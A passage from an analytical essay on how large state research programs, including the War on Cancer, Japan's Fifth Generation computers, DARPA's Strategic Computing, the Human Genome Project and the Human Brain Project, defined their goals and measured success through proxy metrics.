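By the mid-1980s NCI had set itself the goal of halving age-adjusted cancer mortality by 2000, which was much clearer than the goal Congress had given it. An outsider could check this from death certificates. Bailar and Smith thought it unrealistic, and in 1997 Bailar and Gornik wrote that hopes for a substantial reduction by 2000 were "clearly misplaced". NCI missed the target by a wide margin. It had also judged its past record by survival, even though it used mortality for its future goal.

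The next deadline was looser. In February 2003, NCI's director, Andrew von Eschenbach, told the advisory board that he had set a "challenge goal" of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015 (*NCI Director Sets A Goal*, The Cancer Letter, 2003). When board members questioned him that June, he denied that the goal was unrealistic, and in an October budget document he wrote, "We will not fail!" (von Eschenbach, 2003).

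Taken literally, the goal was very demanding. Von Eschenbach took it less literally in an interview with Miller (2003) in the NCI publication *2015*. He said that doctors would eliminate many cancers and control the rest, so that people lived with the disease instead of dying from it, but that the goal did not mean curing cancer. Later in the interview he spoke of premature death, and by the end he described the purpose as "reducing the burden of cancer", which even a 5 percent reduction would achieve.

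Von Eschenbach was optimistic because he believed knowledge was growing exponentially. He compared it to a penny that doubles every day for a month. As one strong indicator, he cited the rise in published cancer papers, from about 130,000 by 1971 to almost 1.5 million. The number of papers is a proxy measure, an easily counted quantity used in place of one that is hard to count. It shows how much researchers were writing but gives patients very little indication of when a treatment will arrive. Von Eschenbach himself said that the understanding in the papers mattered more than their number.

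The goal nonetheless shaped discussion of the budget. *A Message from NCI Director Dr. Andrew C. von Eschenbach* recounts that Senator Arlen Specter had asked what it would take to reach the goal five years early. Von Eschenbach left NCI in 2006, still calling the goal important. In 2015 nearly 600,000 Americans died of cancer. The goal, as he described it in 2003, had no stopping rule, so missing it did not oblige NCI to do anything.

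It is hard to say whether the program drifted. Its emphasis moved from curing cancer to lowering mortality and then to controlling the disease, but NCI stated its targets publicly, and Congress had never set a legal objective for NCI to depart from.

### Success at something else

The decline that Bailar and Gornik found continued for decades. By 2022, according to the American Cancer Society, age-adjusted cancer mortality was about a third below its 1991 peak, a large improvement but still short of the halving that NCI had wanted by 2000. The society credits less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Bailar and Gornik had expected mortality to keep falling because of past reductions in smoking, so the decline alone does not refute their doubts about treatment research.

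The program's defenders have better evidence in the biology. Thompson says that within ten years of the Act, Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop had discovered the first cancer-causing genes in our own cells, and that the Act paid for the tools behind later treatments. Memorial Sloan Kettering reports that about a third of cancer patients now receive immunotherapy, which turns the immune system against tumors. Metastatic melanoma, a skin cancer that has spread, was once among the deadliest cancers, and doctors can now cure more than half of cases. Frank Rauscher, who ran NCI from 1972 to 1976, suggested in a statement published by the Cancer History Project that the discovery of cancer genes may be one of the program's most important legacies.

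These are real achievements, and few people in 1971 expected them. It is less clear how many of them resulted from the Act. NCI had existed since 1937 and was already spending nearly $200 million a year, so some of this research would have happened anyway. Varmus, the defenders' best example, also had little sympathy for the original idea. As NCI's director in 2011, he described cancer as a complex group of diseases arising from "fundamental aspects of our biology", which is roughly what Spiegelman's side had argued forty years earlier.

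Critics of government missions consider the program a failure. In *Learning from Overrated Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies*, Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula (2024) use it as one of three cases of failed or overrated missions. They blame unrealistic hopes of a cure and neglect of prevention, whose share of NCI's budget fell from 11 percent to 7 percent between 2000 and 2010. They acknowledge substantial advances in basic research and treatment, but cite scholars who think patients have gained much less.

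Their case has two weaknesses. They list a cure by 1976 as the program's deadline to show that it meets the OECD's criteria for a mission, but the program's boosters had promised that, and neither Nixon nor the Act's statement of purpose had. They also cite 68 scientists who complained in 1992 that the program had not stopped the growth in cancer deaths, but their account omits the long fall in mortality that had just begun.

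A program can do a lot of good while missing its stated goal, and Mazzucato counts spillovers as partial success. It is harder to settle who decides whether that good is enough. Most of the favorable judgments cited here come from people who ran the program or worked at institutions it funded. They may be right, but they chose what to count after seeing the results.

To get an agreed standard, the Senate asked NCI to convene a committee on how to measure progress. In 1990 the committee recommended mortality, incidence and survival as the central measures, supplemented by early signs, such as reduced smoking, and by advances in knowledge that might help later. This was a sensible scheme, but it came nearly two decades after the Act, from a committee that NCI itself had convened. It also did not settle the argument over which measures to use, since Bailar and Gornik cited the report in 1997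 and then explained why they would rely on mortality alone.

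## Two earlier state programs for machine intelligence

Congress gave the War on Cancer no measure of success, and people argued over one for decades. Japan's government avoided that problem when it launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982 to build a new kind of computer. The project's engineers had a target for logical inferences per second and reached it, but they did not produce the intelligent machines the project was famous for promising.

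A year later the American agency DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative, partly in response to Japan's program. These two programs are the closest public precedents for what the frontier labs say they are doing, because both governments wanted working intelligent machines as well as more AI research.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) sponsored Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and, with Japanese computer companies, set up a research institute, ICOT, to run it. Earlier generations had used vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits, and the name implied another advance of that size. The planners wanted machines that could draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge and communicate with people in ordinary language. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002), a history of the American program, traces much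 of the motive to a hope of automatic translation.

ICOT based its work on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer answers a question by proving the answer from them. Given a rule defining grandparents and the facts that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carla's father, it can work out that Ann is Carla's grandmother. Each application of a rule counts as roughly one logical inference. *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, ICOT's closing account, calls this kind of inference the "kernel function" of future knowledge processing.

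A typical workstation of the time performed about 100,000 logical inferences per second. The planners wanted a prototype that could perform between 100 million and 1 billion, mostly by having many processors work at once. Inferences per second was a proxy measure, since it measured how fast a machine applied its rules but not whether the rules were true or covered the question. For example, a faster computer would still fail to identify Ann if it had no rule about grandparents.

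### What ICOT built

*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. Other figures are higher in yen, at almost ¥57 billion, but lower in dollars, at about $320 million, so the dollar cost depends heavily on the exchange rate used. In any year the project cost less than 1 percent of what the electronics and communications equipment industry spent on research and development.

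MITI did not commit all the money at the start. ICOT planned each of its three stages at the end of the previous one, and its research budget depended on results, much as Mazzucato later recommended for missions.

By 1992 ICOT had built a family of parallel inference machines with about 1,000 processors in total. It had also written a programming language for them, KL1, and an operating system that divided work among the processors. ICOT reported that the machines ran its test problems several dozen to several hundred times as fast as a single processor. Its demonstrations included a legal reasoning system, a theorem prover and a database that researchers tried on biological data.

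The project impressed foreign evaluators. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) praised the use of logic as a single framework for designing both machines and software. He credited parallel processing with getting the project to its target of 100 million inferences per second, and called the amount of software written in about two and a half years "nearly unbelievable". In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Tärnlund reported the same speed and ranked the work "on par with the best in the world". MITI's own committee also found major contributions, though it leaned heavily toward justifying the project.

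The two foreigners were more independent than the committee, but both came from research on automated reasoning and shared ICOT's faith in logic. Tärnlund counted the project's validation of parts of the logic programming approach as a success. Both evaluators were well placed to judge whether the machines worked as designed, but someone who doubted that logic was the way to machine intelligence might have asked different questions.

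The evaluators' number also needs qualifying, because it was at the bottom of the planners' original range and ICOT reached it in KL1. In ordinary logic programming, a computer that follows one rule to a dead end goes back and tries another. This is useful for solving problems but hard to divide among hundreds of processors. A computer running KL1 commits to a rule and does not go back. Programmers had to write any such search themselves, and critics think this gave up much of the advantage of using logic. If they are right, ICOT gained speed partly by giving up some of the reasoning ability it was trying to speed up.

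ICOT did not build a computer that could hold a general conversation, and in its closing account it still listed natural language processing among the fields to which it expected to apply its technology "in the near future". Ordinary commercial workstations soon overtook its special hardware, and few people outside the project had a reason to buy it. According to Roland and Shiman, the American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew over the decade.

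The project's defenders say that critics have judged it by the wrong standard. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue in *Japan's technology policy* that industrial competitiveness was never the goal, and that the government was paying for basic research to benefit the international community. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that ICOT had little to sell, but a weaker one to the complaint that it never built intelligent computers, because basic research on parallel logic programming could succeed completely without producing one.

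The speed target had been in the plan from the beginning, so it would be unfair to say the project drifted away from its broader aim. But engineers could work directly on inferences per second and measure each year how far they still had to go. They had no comparable way to tell how close they were to a machine that understood what it knew. They therefore finished the measurable part of the project, and its evaluators had a good deal to praise.

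### Strategic Computing's two designs

The American program began with a disagreement between two DARPA officials. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office and had helped design the forerunner of the internet, pictured the work as a pyramid, with shared research facilities at the bottom, microchips, computer designs and AI software above them, and machine intelligence at the top. He expected advances in the lower layers to make the higher ones possible and did not want to specify the results too closely.

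DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress and the armed services would want to see what they were buying. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* reports that Kahn thought it largely futile to name specific applications. Cooper did not think research was predictable either, but he needed a larger budget. The published plan included both Kahn's pyramid and a timetable for three military demonstrations.

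DARPA's 1983 plan, *Strategic Computing*, gave its overall goal as a "broad line of machine intelligence technology", with demonstrations of its use in defense. A broad line of technology has no obvious point of completion. The demonstrations were more definite, and DARPA expected them to "pull" the technology along by creating demand for it. The agency estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million.

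The plan included many numbers, many of them about expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. DARPA estimated that a self-driving military vehicle would need about 6,500 rules and have to apply 7,000 per second. Existing systems averaged 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 per second. The vehicle's vision would need 10 to 100 billion computer instructions per second, while the most powerful conventional machines could execute 30 to 40 million.

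DARPA estimated how much computing power the vehicle would need by scaling up from laboratory experiments, assuming the same methods would work outdoors. Nobody knew whether they would, so the figures had the same weakness as Japan's inferences per second. Unlike Japan, DARPA had also promised to field a vehicle that people could watch in operation.

### The three demonstrations

| Demonstration | What DARPA envisaged in 1983 | What the program produced |
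|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | A reconnaissance vehicle that could plan and drive a route of up to 50 km across country, at speeds of up to 60 km/h | A vehicle that reached 20 km/h on a test road and made some cross-country runs |
| Pilot's associate | A talking assistant that would handle routine cockpit chores, detect faults and advise on tactics | Some useful components, but no complete assistant |
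| Naval battle management | A system that would infer an enemy's intentions, propose responses and forecast their results | Two expert systems that helped the navy with planning and analysis |

The land vehicle was the program's showpiece. Clinton Kelly, who managed it, asked vision researchers what milestones would be reasonable and then, by his own account, "sort of added twenty percent". The researchers objected, and the two sides settled on a schedule that Kelly thought was too easy and the researchers thought was too hard.

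At the first demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle covered 1,016 meters of fairly straight paved road near Denver in 1,060 seconds, a slow walking pace. The rules let it drive blind for up to a quarter of the distance, and it needed less than that. Later demonstrations added curves, a turnaround and obstacles. In the summer of 1987 it became the first autonomous vehicle to drive cross-country on a route it had chosen itself, using a digital map and its sensors. That November it averaged 14 km/h on the road, 4 km/h faster than the milestone required, and steered around plastic trash cans.

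The vehicle met its milestones, but its vision remained unreliable. Roland and Shiman report that the system's performance varied from day to day with the light. Shadows, dirt on the road and patches of fresh asphalt also interfered with it. The engineers needed different road-following programs for flat ground, hills and curves. Because another public test was always a few months away, the main contractor, Martin Marietta, chose methods that would get the vehicle through it. One supplier's obstacle-avoidance software was so specialized that it worked only on roads, and the supplier could not test it in a parking lot.

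Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told DARPA in 1987 that the project was "too much demo-driven". He thought the contractor was spending much of its effort looking for existing techniques instead of using the new research. DARPA dropped the milestones soon afterward and canceled the project in April 1988. Roland and Shiman conclude that the project's demonstrations stifled the research that Cooper had expected them to advance.

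The army, which was supposed to be the customer, had never shown much interest. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, and would make an easy target. He had misunderstood the purpose of a test vehicle, which suggests that the army had little to do with it.

The navy was much more involved. DARPA set up a test room near the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet in Hawaii and fed it the same data the headquarters received. Naval officers tried out each version of the software and told the developers what to change. By 1987 one system, which tracked the readiness of ships and helped assign them, could do in ninety minutes work that took the staff fifteen hours. The navy used it routinely. A second system went to sea on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* and proved useful, although it could not keep up with events.

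This contrast supports the idea that a program does better when its user is close at hand, as NASA and the wartime army were. Roland and Shiman draw the same lesson. But the projects also differed in technical difficulty. The naval systems worked with records and messages, while the land vehicle depended on computer vision, which turned out to be the hardest problem in the program. Shadows confused the vehicle, and more enthusiasm from the army would not have fixed that.

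The pilot's associate fell in between. The air force took a strong interest, and the two competing teams of contractors paid half the costs because they hoped to win a fighter contract. One air force scientist recalled that the specification had become "an almost philosophical document", with no detailed performance requirements. The scientist considered this an advantage because it left the researchers free to explore. The program ended without producing the complete assistant that DARPA had described.

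Results in the underlying research were just as uneven. Researchers met their goal of building software that could recognize 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker. Work on understanding written English also beat its targets. But nobody produced a general vision system or a general-purpose expert system that users could adapt to any field. The speech target was a good one because it was close to what a user would want, so a system that met it would already be useful. A system could apply 7,000 rules per second without being useful.

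### From intelligence to speed

By the late 1980s, some parts of the program were doing better than others. Congress and a new deficit law had cut its funds. The administration had requested $142 million for 1986, but DARPA ended up with about $104 million to spend. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in late 1987, did not believe that anyone could direct a technology as complex as machine intelligence from Washington. He compared good research management to riding a wave, and declined to put more money into expert systems that showed little promise.

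The trend at that point was parallel computing. Stephen Squires, who managed the program's work on computer design, had backed machines that linked large numbers of processors when many experts doubted that such machines had a future. He wanted a computer that could perform a trillion operations per second by 1996. The speed was at first meant for running AI, but Roland and Shiman write that by 1991 Squires had "a single-minded, even obsessive, commitment to speed as an end in itself".

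The new machines were better suited to large scientific calculations than to the AI programs of the day, most of which ran their steps in sequence. DARPA joined other agencies in a high-performance computing program aimed at these calculations, which they called "grand challenges". The agencies published their plan in 1989, and Congress passed a law to support it in December 1991. Strategic Computing remained a budget heading until June 30, 1993, when it ended without announcement. By then, its pyramid diagram was being reused in publicity for high-performance computing.

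The government adopted high-performance computing openly, after a published plan, hearings and a vote, so that decision was not drift. Giving up on machine intelligence was closer to drift, because it involved no comparable public process. According to Roland and Shiman, DARPA kept the old program out of view while money continued to flow into its budget category. Congress, which had paid for the attempt, never asked for an account of how it had gone.

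DARPA could point out that its 1983 plan allowed the choice of demonstrations to change and made funding after the third year depend on progress. This gave its managers good authority to replace the land vehicle. Those provisions are harder to apply to the program's overall goal. DARPA expected spending to decline as the program achieved its goals, and the plan made no provision for what the agency should do or say if the program fell short.

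The redirection was sensible because parallel computers were improving quickly and general expert systems were not, so it would have been wasteful to keep dividing the money as if both were on schedule. DARPA was at fault for not announcing that machine intelligence was out of reach for now and asking Congress to approve a different goal. By the definition used here, the change was drift, though toward a better use of the money.

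This judgment calls for some caution because it rests mainly on one history, by Roland and Shiman, which DARPA commissioned and then stopped supporting. An official had worried that a favorable book would look like a whitewash and that a critical one would help the agency's enemies. Roland and Shiman never got full access to DARPA's records, though they filled some of the gap with interviews and papers from former employees' attics and basements. They also found that veterans of the program disagreed about its goals, and someone who had always thought of it as a supercomputer program would see no drift.

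### The defenders' case

DARPA spent just over $1 billion on Strategic Computing in all. Its defenders can name several things that the money bought.

Kahn had wanted to rebuild American computer research after the budget cuts of the 1970s, and Roland and Shiman count that rebuilding among the program's clearest successes. DARPA gave researchers modern equipment and supported a service that manufactured experimental chips for universities, so a graduate student could design a chip and get a working copy back. The value of this training is hard to measure, but many of the people who received it would probably have had fewer opportunities without the program.

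The program also helped turn massively parallel computers from a doubtful idea into working products, but the machines were very hard to program. In 1993 congressional investigators criticized DARPA for overemphasizing hardware when the software was still too primitive to make good use of it. Thinking Machines, one of the two manufacturers the agency had favored most, filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

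The most striking claim is that DART, logistics software that the American military used in the 1991 Gulf War, contributed enough to the war effort to justify everything the program had spent on AI. Roland and Shiman repeat the claim without giving a calculation, so it is best treated as a sign of how much users liked DART. DART was also added later and was not one of the three demonstrations of 1983, which makes it a valuable spillover, like the cancer genes that NCI's defenders cite.

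Roland and Shiman think DARPA probably spent the money as well as any government research program does, but that it failed to achieve what it had promised. A member of Congress who voted for the program in 1983 had reason to be satisfied ten years later only if the goal had been better computer research rather than machine intelligence.

### Judging a goal by its first program

Most of the abilities the two governments wanted eventually arrived. Computers now converse, translate, recognize objects and drive cars, mostly using neural networks, which learn from large numbers of examples instead of depending on rules written by experts. Strategic Computing, the American program, had discounted neural networks, but an early sign of their promise came from the successor to a vehicle that Carnegie Mellon had built with the program's money. The successor, funded by another DARPA program, used neural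 networks to drive at up to 62 miles per hour on the highway.

*ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's history on gwern.net, suggests that many of the program's goals were premature, which fits what happened later. A failed first attempt is good evidence about the method it used, but much weaker evidence about whether the goal is possible. In 1993 a skeptic could fairly have said that hand-written rules were not leading to general intelligence, but would have been wrong to add that no machine would ever hold a conversation, because the programs had tested only a few methods on the computers of their day.

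An outsider can check whether a computer recognizes 10,000 spoken words or drives 50 km across country. But neither government ever said what a machine would have to do to count as intelligent, so no one can tell whether today's systems meet that goal.

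## The Human Genome Project and the Human Brain Project

Two large biology programs allow a clearer comparison than the Japanese and American computing programs, because one had a defined product and the other did not. The Human Genome Project, which the American government began funding in 1988, set out to read the full sequence of human DNA and delivered it two years early. The Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013, promised among other things to simulate the human brain on a computer, but it never produced the simulation. The programs also differed in several other ways, so their goals may not explain the difference in results.

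### What the genome planners promised

DNA is a long molecule built from four chemical units called bases, written A, T, G and C. The human genome has about 3 billion pairs of bases, and sequencing it means working out their order. In the Human Genome Project's first plan, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy (DOE) committed to a complete human sequence. They also wanted maps of the chromosomes and the sequences of several simpler organisms.

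The planners first had to decide whose genome to sequence. They chose a composite from many sources, mostly cells that laboratories had kept for years, to serve as a standard for comparing other people's DNA. They presumed that the parts that matter most are much the same in everyone, though some people had objected that humans vary too much for one sequence to be useful. The planners could reasonably have chosen one person's genome, or a hundred people's, and "the human genome" would then have meant something different.

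The agencies admitted that they could not yet sequence the human genome. They expected to have about $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion in all. Laboratories that routinely sequenced DNA spent $2 to $5 per base pair, so the whole genome would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion. One person with the best available machine could sequence about 2,000 base pairs a day and would have needed more than 4,000 years to finish the genome.

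The agencies behind the Human Genome Project made cheaper sequencing the first goal. They aimed to cut the cost to 50 cents per base pair within five years, and they would not consider sequencing even one whole human chromosome until they reached that cost. This condition was close to a stopping rule, and it applied before the most expensive work began. But it was incomplete, because the agencies did not say when they would give up if costs stayed high. In that case, they would review the technology and recommend what to develop next.

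### Three plans in eight years

The agencies replaced the first plan two years early because, according to DOE, the work had gone unexpectedly well. The third and last plan came in 1998. The sequencing targets became more demanding each time:

| Plan | Main sequencing targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | A cost of 50 cents per base pair, and 10 million base pairs of human DNA, by 1995 | Replaced in 1993. The cost was about 50 cents by 1998 |
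| 1993 | 80 million base pairs from all organisms by September 1998, and the capacity to sequence 50 million a year | 291 million base pairs, of which 180 million were human, and a capacity of 90 million a year |
| 1998 | A working draft of at least 90 percent of the genome by the end of 2001, and the complete sequence by the end of 2003 | Draft published in February 2001, and the project finished in April 2003 |

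Collins and Galas (1993), in *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, also reported that the goal of training 600 researchers a year had proved unattainable, and they dropped the numerical target. They warned that laboratories could not yet sequence fast enough to finish the genome, and that finishing by 2005 would require $100 million a year for sequencing technology alone. The project's entire 1993 budget was $170.6 million, against a projected need of $218.9 million. DOE (1993) put the following year's budget at about $170 million, still below the level the planners had assumed.

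By October 1998 the Human Genome Project had finished only about 6 percent of the human sequence, yet the agencies moved the completion date up from 2005 to 2003. Francis Collins, who ran the NIH side of the project, called the new goals "ambitious, even audacious" in a statement from NHGRI, the NIH institute responsible. He was right, but anyone could calculate how much faster the laboratories would have to work to meet them.

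### What "complete" left out

The Human Genome Project declared its sequence complete in 2003, although the sequence still had gaps. The agencies allowed at most one error in 10,000 base pairs. They aimed for a continuous sequence but accepted gaps that nobody could close, provided researchers recorded the size and position of each. They also measured completeness only over the part of the genome that contains most of the genes. Their final target was to sequence 95 percent of that part, and the project reached about 99 percent.

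About 8 percent of the genome was still missing. Much of it lay around the middles of the chromosomes, where the same stretches of DNA repeat many times. Sequencing machines of the period read DNA in short pieces, which researchers put in order by matching the overlaps. Long repeats were hard to assemble this way because many of the pieces looked alike. In 2022 an international group, the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium, published the first human sequence without gaps, using machines that could read much longer pieces. The cells it used had no Y chromosome, so a complete Y sequence was not published until 2023.

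The Human Genome Project therefore finished about twenty years before anyone had read every base. Its claim to have finished was honest, because the agencies had published the accuracy standard and the treatment of gaps beforehand, and other scientists could see what was missing. But the end test was a convention. Under a stricter one, the same sequence would have counted as incomplete, and the project would have missed its deadline by almost two decades.

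The convention also became more precise during the project. In 1990, "finished" sequence meant only sequence whose accuracy someone had adequately confirmed. A program can evidently start with a rough test of completion and improve it later. Here even the rough test described a definite object, and the sequence was public, so a skeptical laboratory could check it by resequencing part of the same DNA.

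Other parts of the project's purpose were less exact. The planners wanted to locate every human gene, and estimated that there were 50,000 to 100,000. Biologists now count about 20,000 that carry instructions for proteins. The error did not affect the test for completion, because laboratories could sequence the DNA without knowing how many genes it held. The planners also expected the sequence to help doctors treat some of the more than 4,000 known genetic diseases, but they did not make completion depend on any treatment. The sequence stood in for those hopes much as the moon landing had stood in for winning the Cold War.

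The American government spent about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars on the Human Genome Project, slightly less than planned. The worldwide cost was higher, since the two American agencies expected to produce only 60 to 70 percent of the sequence. The Sanger Centre in Britain and laboratories in other countries did the rest.

### A fixed share for ethics

The planners set aside about 3 percent of the budget for ethical, legal and social questions. They asked, for example, whether employers and insurers would discriminate against people with certain genes, and how people would cope with being diagnosed with an untreatable disease. The money paid for research grants, workshops, public meetings and teaching materials. Congress later required NIH to spend at least 5 percent of its genome budget on these questions.

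Evaluators rated the research more highly than its effect on policy. In 1992 a House committee called for an independent body to review genetic policy, because the program had no reliable way to turn studies into rules. In 1996 a committee appointed by the two agencies recommended separating the research program from policy advising. Congress did not pass a general law against genetic discrimination by health insurers and employers until 2008, five years after the project ended. The research probably helped prepare for that law, but it is hard to say how much.

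The goals for this work were also much looser than those for sequencing. In 1990 the agencies wanted to define the major issues and "develop initial policy options", which a committee could achieve by writing a report. In 1993 they added a goal of increasing public acceptance of human genetic variation, but gave no way to measure it.

The larger limitation was that sequencing did not have to wait for any of the ethics program's answers. A laboratory was supposed to reach a cost of 50 cents per base pair before starting on a chromosome, but it had no equivalent condition to meet on privacy. The ethics program therefore had a guaranteed budget but placed no written constraint on sequencing. This arrangement made some sense because most of the feared harm would come from insurers and employers using genetic information, and a sequencing laboratory had little control over them. It would be a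 poor model for a technology that could do harm while people were still building it.

### The aim of simulating a brain

The Human Brain Project grew partly out of the Blue Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram started in 2005 at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne with IBM. Markram's team wanted to simulate a small column of a rat's cortex containing about 100,000 neurons. In 2013 the European Commission chose his proposal for the much larger Human Brain Project as one of its first two "flagships", ten-year research programs with planned budgets of about €1 billion each.

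People described the Human Brain Project's goal in different ways. According to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014), the central aim was a computer simulation of the human brain, with tens of billions of neurons and tens of trillions of connections. Markram had said the project could reconstruct and simulate the brain at the level of cells within a decade, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. In *Introducing the Human Brain Project*, Meier, Lippert and colleagues promised a research platform and "unifying models" that supercomputer simulations could validate.

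The original grant proposal was worded even more cautiously. Its aim was to build computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The quotation comes from the project's final evaluation, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024). A reader could take the goal to be the infrastructure, with emulation as a distant hope, or the emulation itself.

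Neuroscientists also did not agree on what would count as a simulation of the brain. It could mean a model with the right cells and the right connections, one with electrical activity like that of a living brain, or one that learns and behaves as a person does. A model could meet one of these standards and fail another. Engineers could also simulate 86 billion neurons, roughly the number in a human brain, but if they connected them at random, the simulation would not explain anything about how the brain works.

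The neuroscientists Yves Frégnac and Gilles Laurent joined the Human Brain Project early on, hoping that its details would become clearer with time. In *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* (2014), they wrote that they thought a large simulation made little sense unless data constrained it and scientists used it to test precise hypotheses. Neither condition held, because nobody had a detailed map of the connections between human neurons, and researchers recorded their data in incompatible formats. Most importantly, in Frégnac and Laurent's view, nobody had formulated the biological hypotheses that the simulation was supposed to test.

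Richard Frackowiak, one of the project's three directors, responded to the complaint about hypotheses by contrasting two methods. In the usual one, a scientist starts with a hypothesis and looks for relevant data. In the other, the scientist starts with masses of data and lets hypotheses emerge from the models. If he was right, critics who asked for the hypotheses first misunderstood the method. But this approach also left outsiders with little to check until the model existed.

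Limited computing power made it harder to choose a test. Pipa and colleagues report that supercomputers typically need several minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large network of individual neurons. At three minutes per second, simulating a day would take six months, which is too slow to study how a brain learns over weeks. Models that treat whole populations of neurons as one unit run much faster, but whether they still simulate the brain depends on how much one thinks individual cells matter.

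### The revolt and the mediation

In the spring of 2014, Markram and the other two directors proposed removing cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behavior, from the core of the project's next phase. Eighteen laboratories left as a result. On July 7, 154 neuroscientists published the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They wrote that the project was "not on course" and had become too narrow, and questioned how its leaders ran it. They said they would refuse to apply for the project's partner grants unless the Commission held a proper review. The threat was serious because about half the budget was supposed to come from partners who raised their own money. More than 750 people had signed by September.

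The two sides were arguing about which research to fund, and neither had a definition of success that would have settled the matter. The signatories did not ask for a more precise test of whether the project had succeeded. They described its original goal as "understanding brain function and its effect on society", which is an even vaguer goal than building a simulation.

The project responded that its "fundamental objective" was to serve the neuroscience, medical and computing communities, according to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter* (2014). Science|Business' *Human Brain project retains the confidence of the EU* (2014) reported that the Commission at first defended the project's right to set its own scope but agreed to look at the management. If the Commission was correct, the directors had the authority to cut cognitive neuroscience, but they had not used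 it very openly. Frégnac and Laurent were concerned that some of the project's own partners had not seen the 180-page draft agreement for the next phase. The change therefore had one of the two marks of drift, a lack of openness.

That autumn the project's board asked Wolfgang Marquardt, head of the Jülich research center in Germany, to lead a mediation. His committee had 27 members from inside and outside the project. On February 26, 2015, the board voted to disband the three-person executive committee, as Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015) reports. The mediators' report followed in March and largely supported the critics. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) notes that the mediators wanted the project to break its proposed simulation into smaller parts. They also asked for the return of cognitive neuroscience,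 fewer priorities and a set of "concrete and achievable long-term objectives", which the project still needed 17 months after its launch.

In a presentation to funders, Human Brain Project (2015) described the Commission's review of the first year's work as positive, with many of the expected goals fulfilled. Grant's *Human Brain Project Reviewed* summarized the verdict of a Commission review panel, apparently the same one, as reform or die. Both descriptions may be fair, since a project can deliver its first reports on time while its managers are in conflict with many researchers in the field.

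### From simulation to infrastructure

The project accepted the mediators' recommendations and put more of its effort into shared tools. By 2016, Amunts, Ebell and colleagues were presenting the work in *The Human Brain Project* as the creation of a European research infrastructure. The main result was EBRAINS, an online collection of brain maps, data sets and modeling software. When the project ended in September 2023, EBRAINS had about 8,500 users at roughly 1,500 institutions.

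The project also cost much less than expected. It received €607 million, of which Scientific American attributes €406 million to the European Union. The €1 billion that the Federation of American Scientists gives as its price was the planned figure. The €607 million includes partners' contributions, as the project's brochure *Spotlights on major achievements* (2023) notes, although Pipa and colleagues describe all of it as EU funding.

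The Human Brain Project produced some good science, but it did not simulate a whole human brain. Researchers built a detailed three-dimensional atlas covering more than 200 areas of the human brain. Others made computer models of individual epilepsy patients, to help surgeons find where seizures begin, and started a clinical trial with 356 patients. The trial had not produced results by the final evaluation.

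Pipa and colleagues nonetheless judged the project a success. They identified its specific objective as building the infrastructure, and found that it had exceeded 9 of its 15 performance indicators, particularly those for how many institutions used EBRAINS or contributed data to it. These are reasonable measures of a research service, but they do not measure understanding of the brain, which the panel acknowledged is still incomplete.

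The panel did criticize parts of the work. It considered the research on brain-inspired AI fragmented and the robotics only partly integrated with the brain models, and it warned that the user figures might include people who had logged in only once. However, the panel was not entirely new to the project. The Commission appointed all five members, who had taken part in some or all of its regular reviews of the project, and the people they interviewed included project leaders.

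Frégnac was less impressed, telling Nature in 2023, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris who had signed the open letter, said that the project had no list of reasonable questions to answer and that its goal was basically to understand the brain. But John Ngai, who directs the American government's brain research initiative, thought a large project could defensibly focus on gathering data when the steps toward a major goal are uncertain. That is a good argument for funding EBRAINS, but the Commission could have funded it as a data-gathering project in 2013.

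Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, doubted that the project would have won its money without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". If he was right, the vague promise helped the applicants win the money but became a burden once they had to spend it.

### Whether the goal made the difference

Supporters of the Human Brain Project often pointed out that biologists had once criticized the Human Genome Project too. Frégnac and Laurent answered that the genome project's goals were well defined and its problems mostly technological. The genome researchers thus had two advantages, since they knew what they had to produce and roughly how to produce it.

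The second advantage may explain more. By 1990 laboratories had already sequenced about 5 million base pairs of human DNA, so they had a working method and needed to make it faster and cheaper. Success was far from certain. The planners warned that improving the existing machines might not be enough, and they also funded entirely new methods. But every stretch of DNA a laboratory finished left less to sequence. Modeling one part of the brain doesn't similarly show how much work remains, because nobody knows which details the rest of the model will need.

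A more precise goal would not have fixed this. Suppose the Commission had asked for a model with 86 billion neurons running at a hundredth of the speed of a real brain. An outsider could have checked both numbers, but engineers might have reached them using invented connections, still without knowing how the brain is wired. Japan's computer scientists similarly reached their target for inferences per second without building an intelligent machine.

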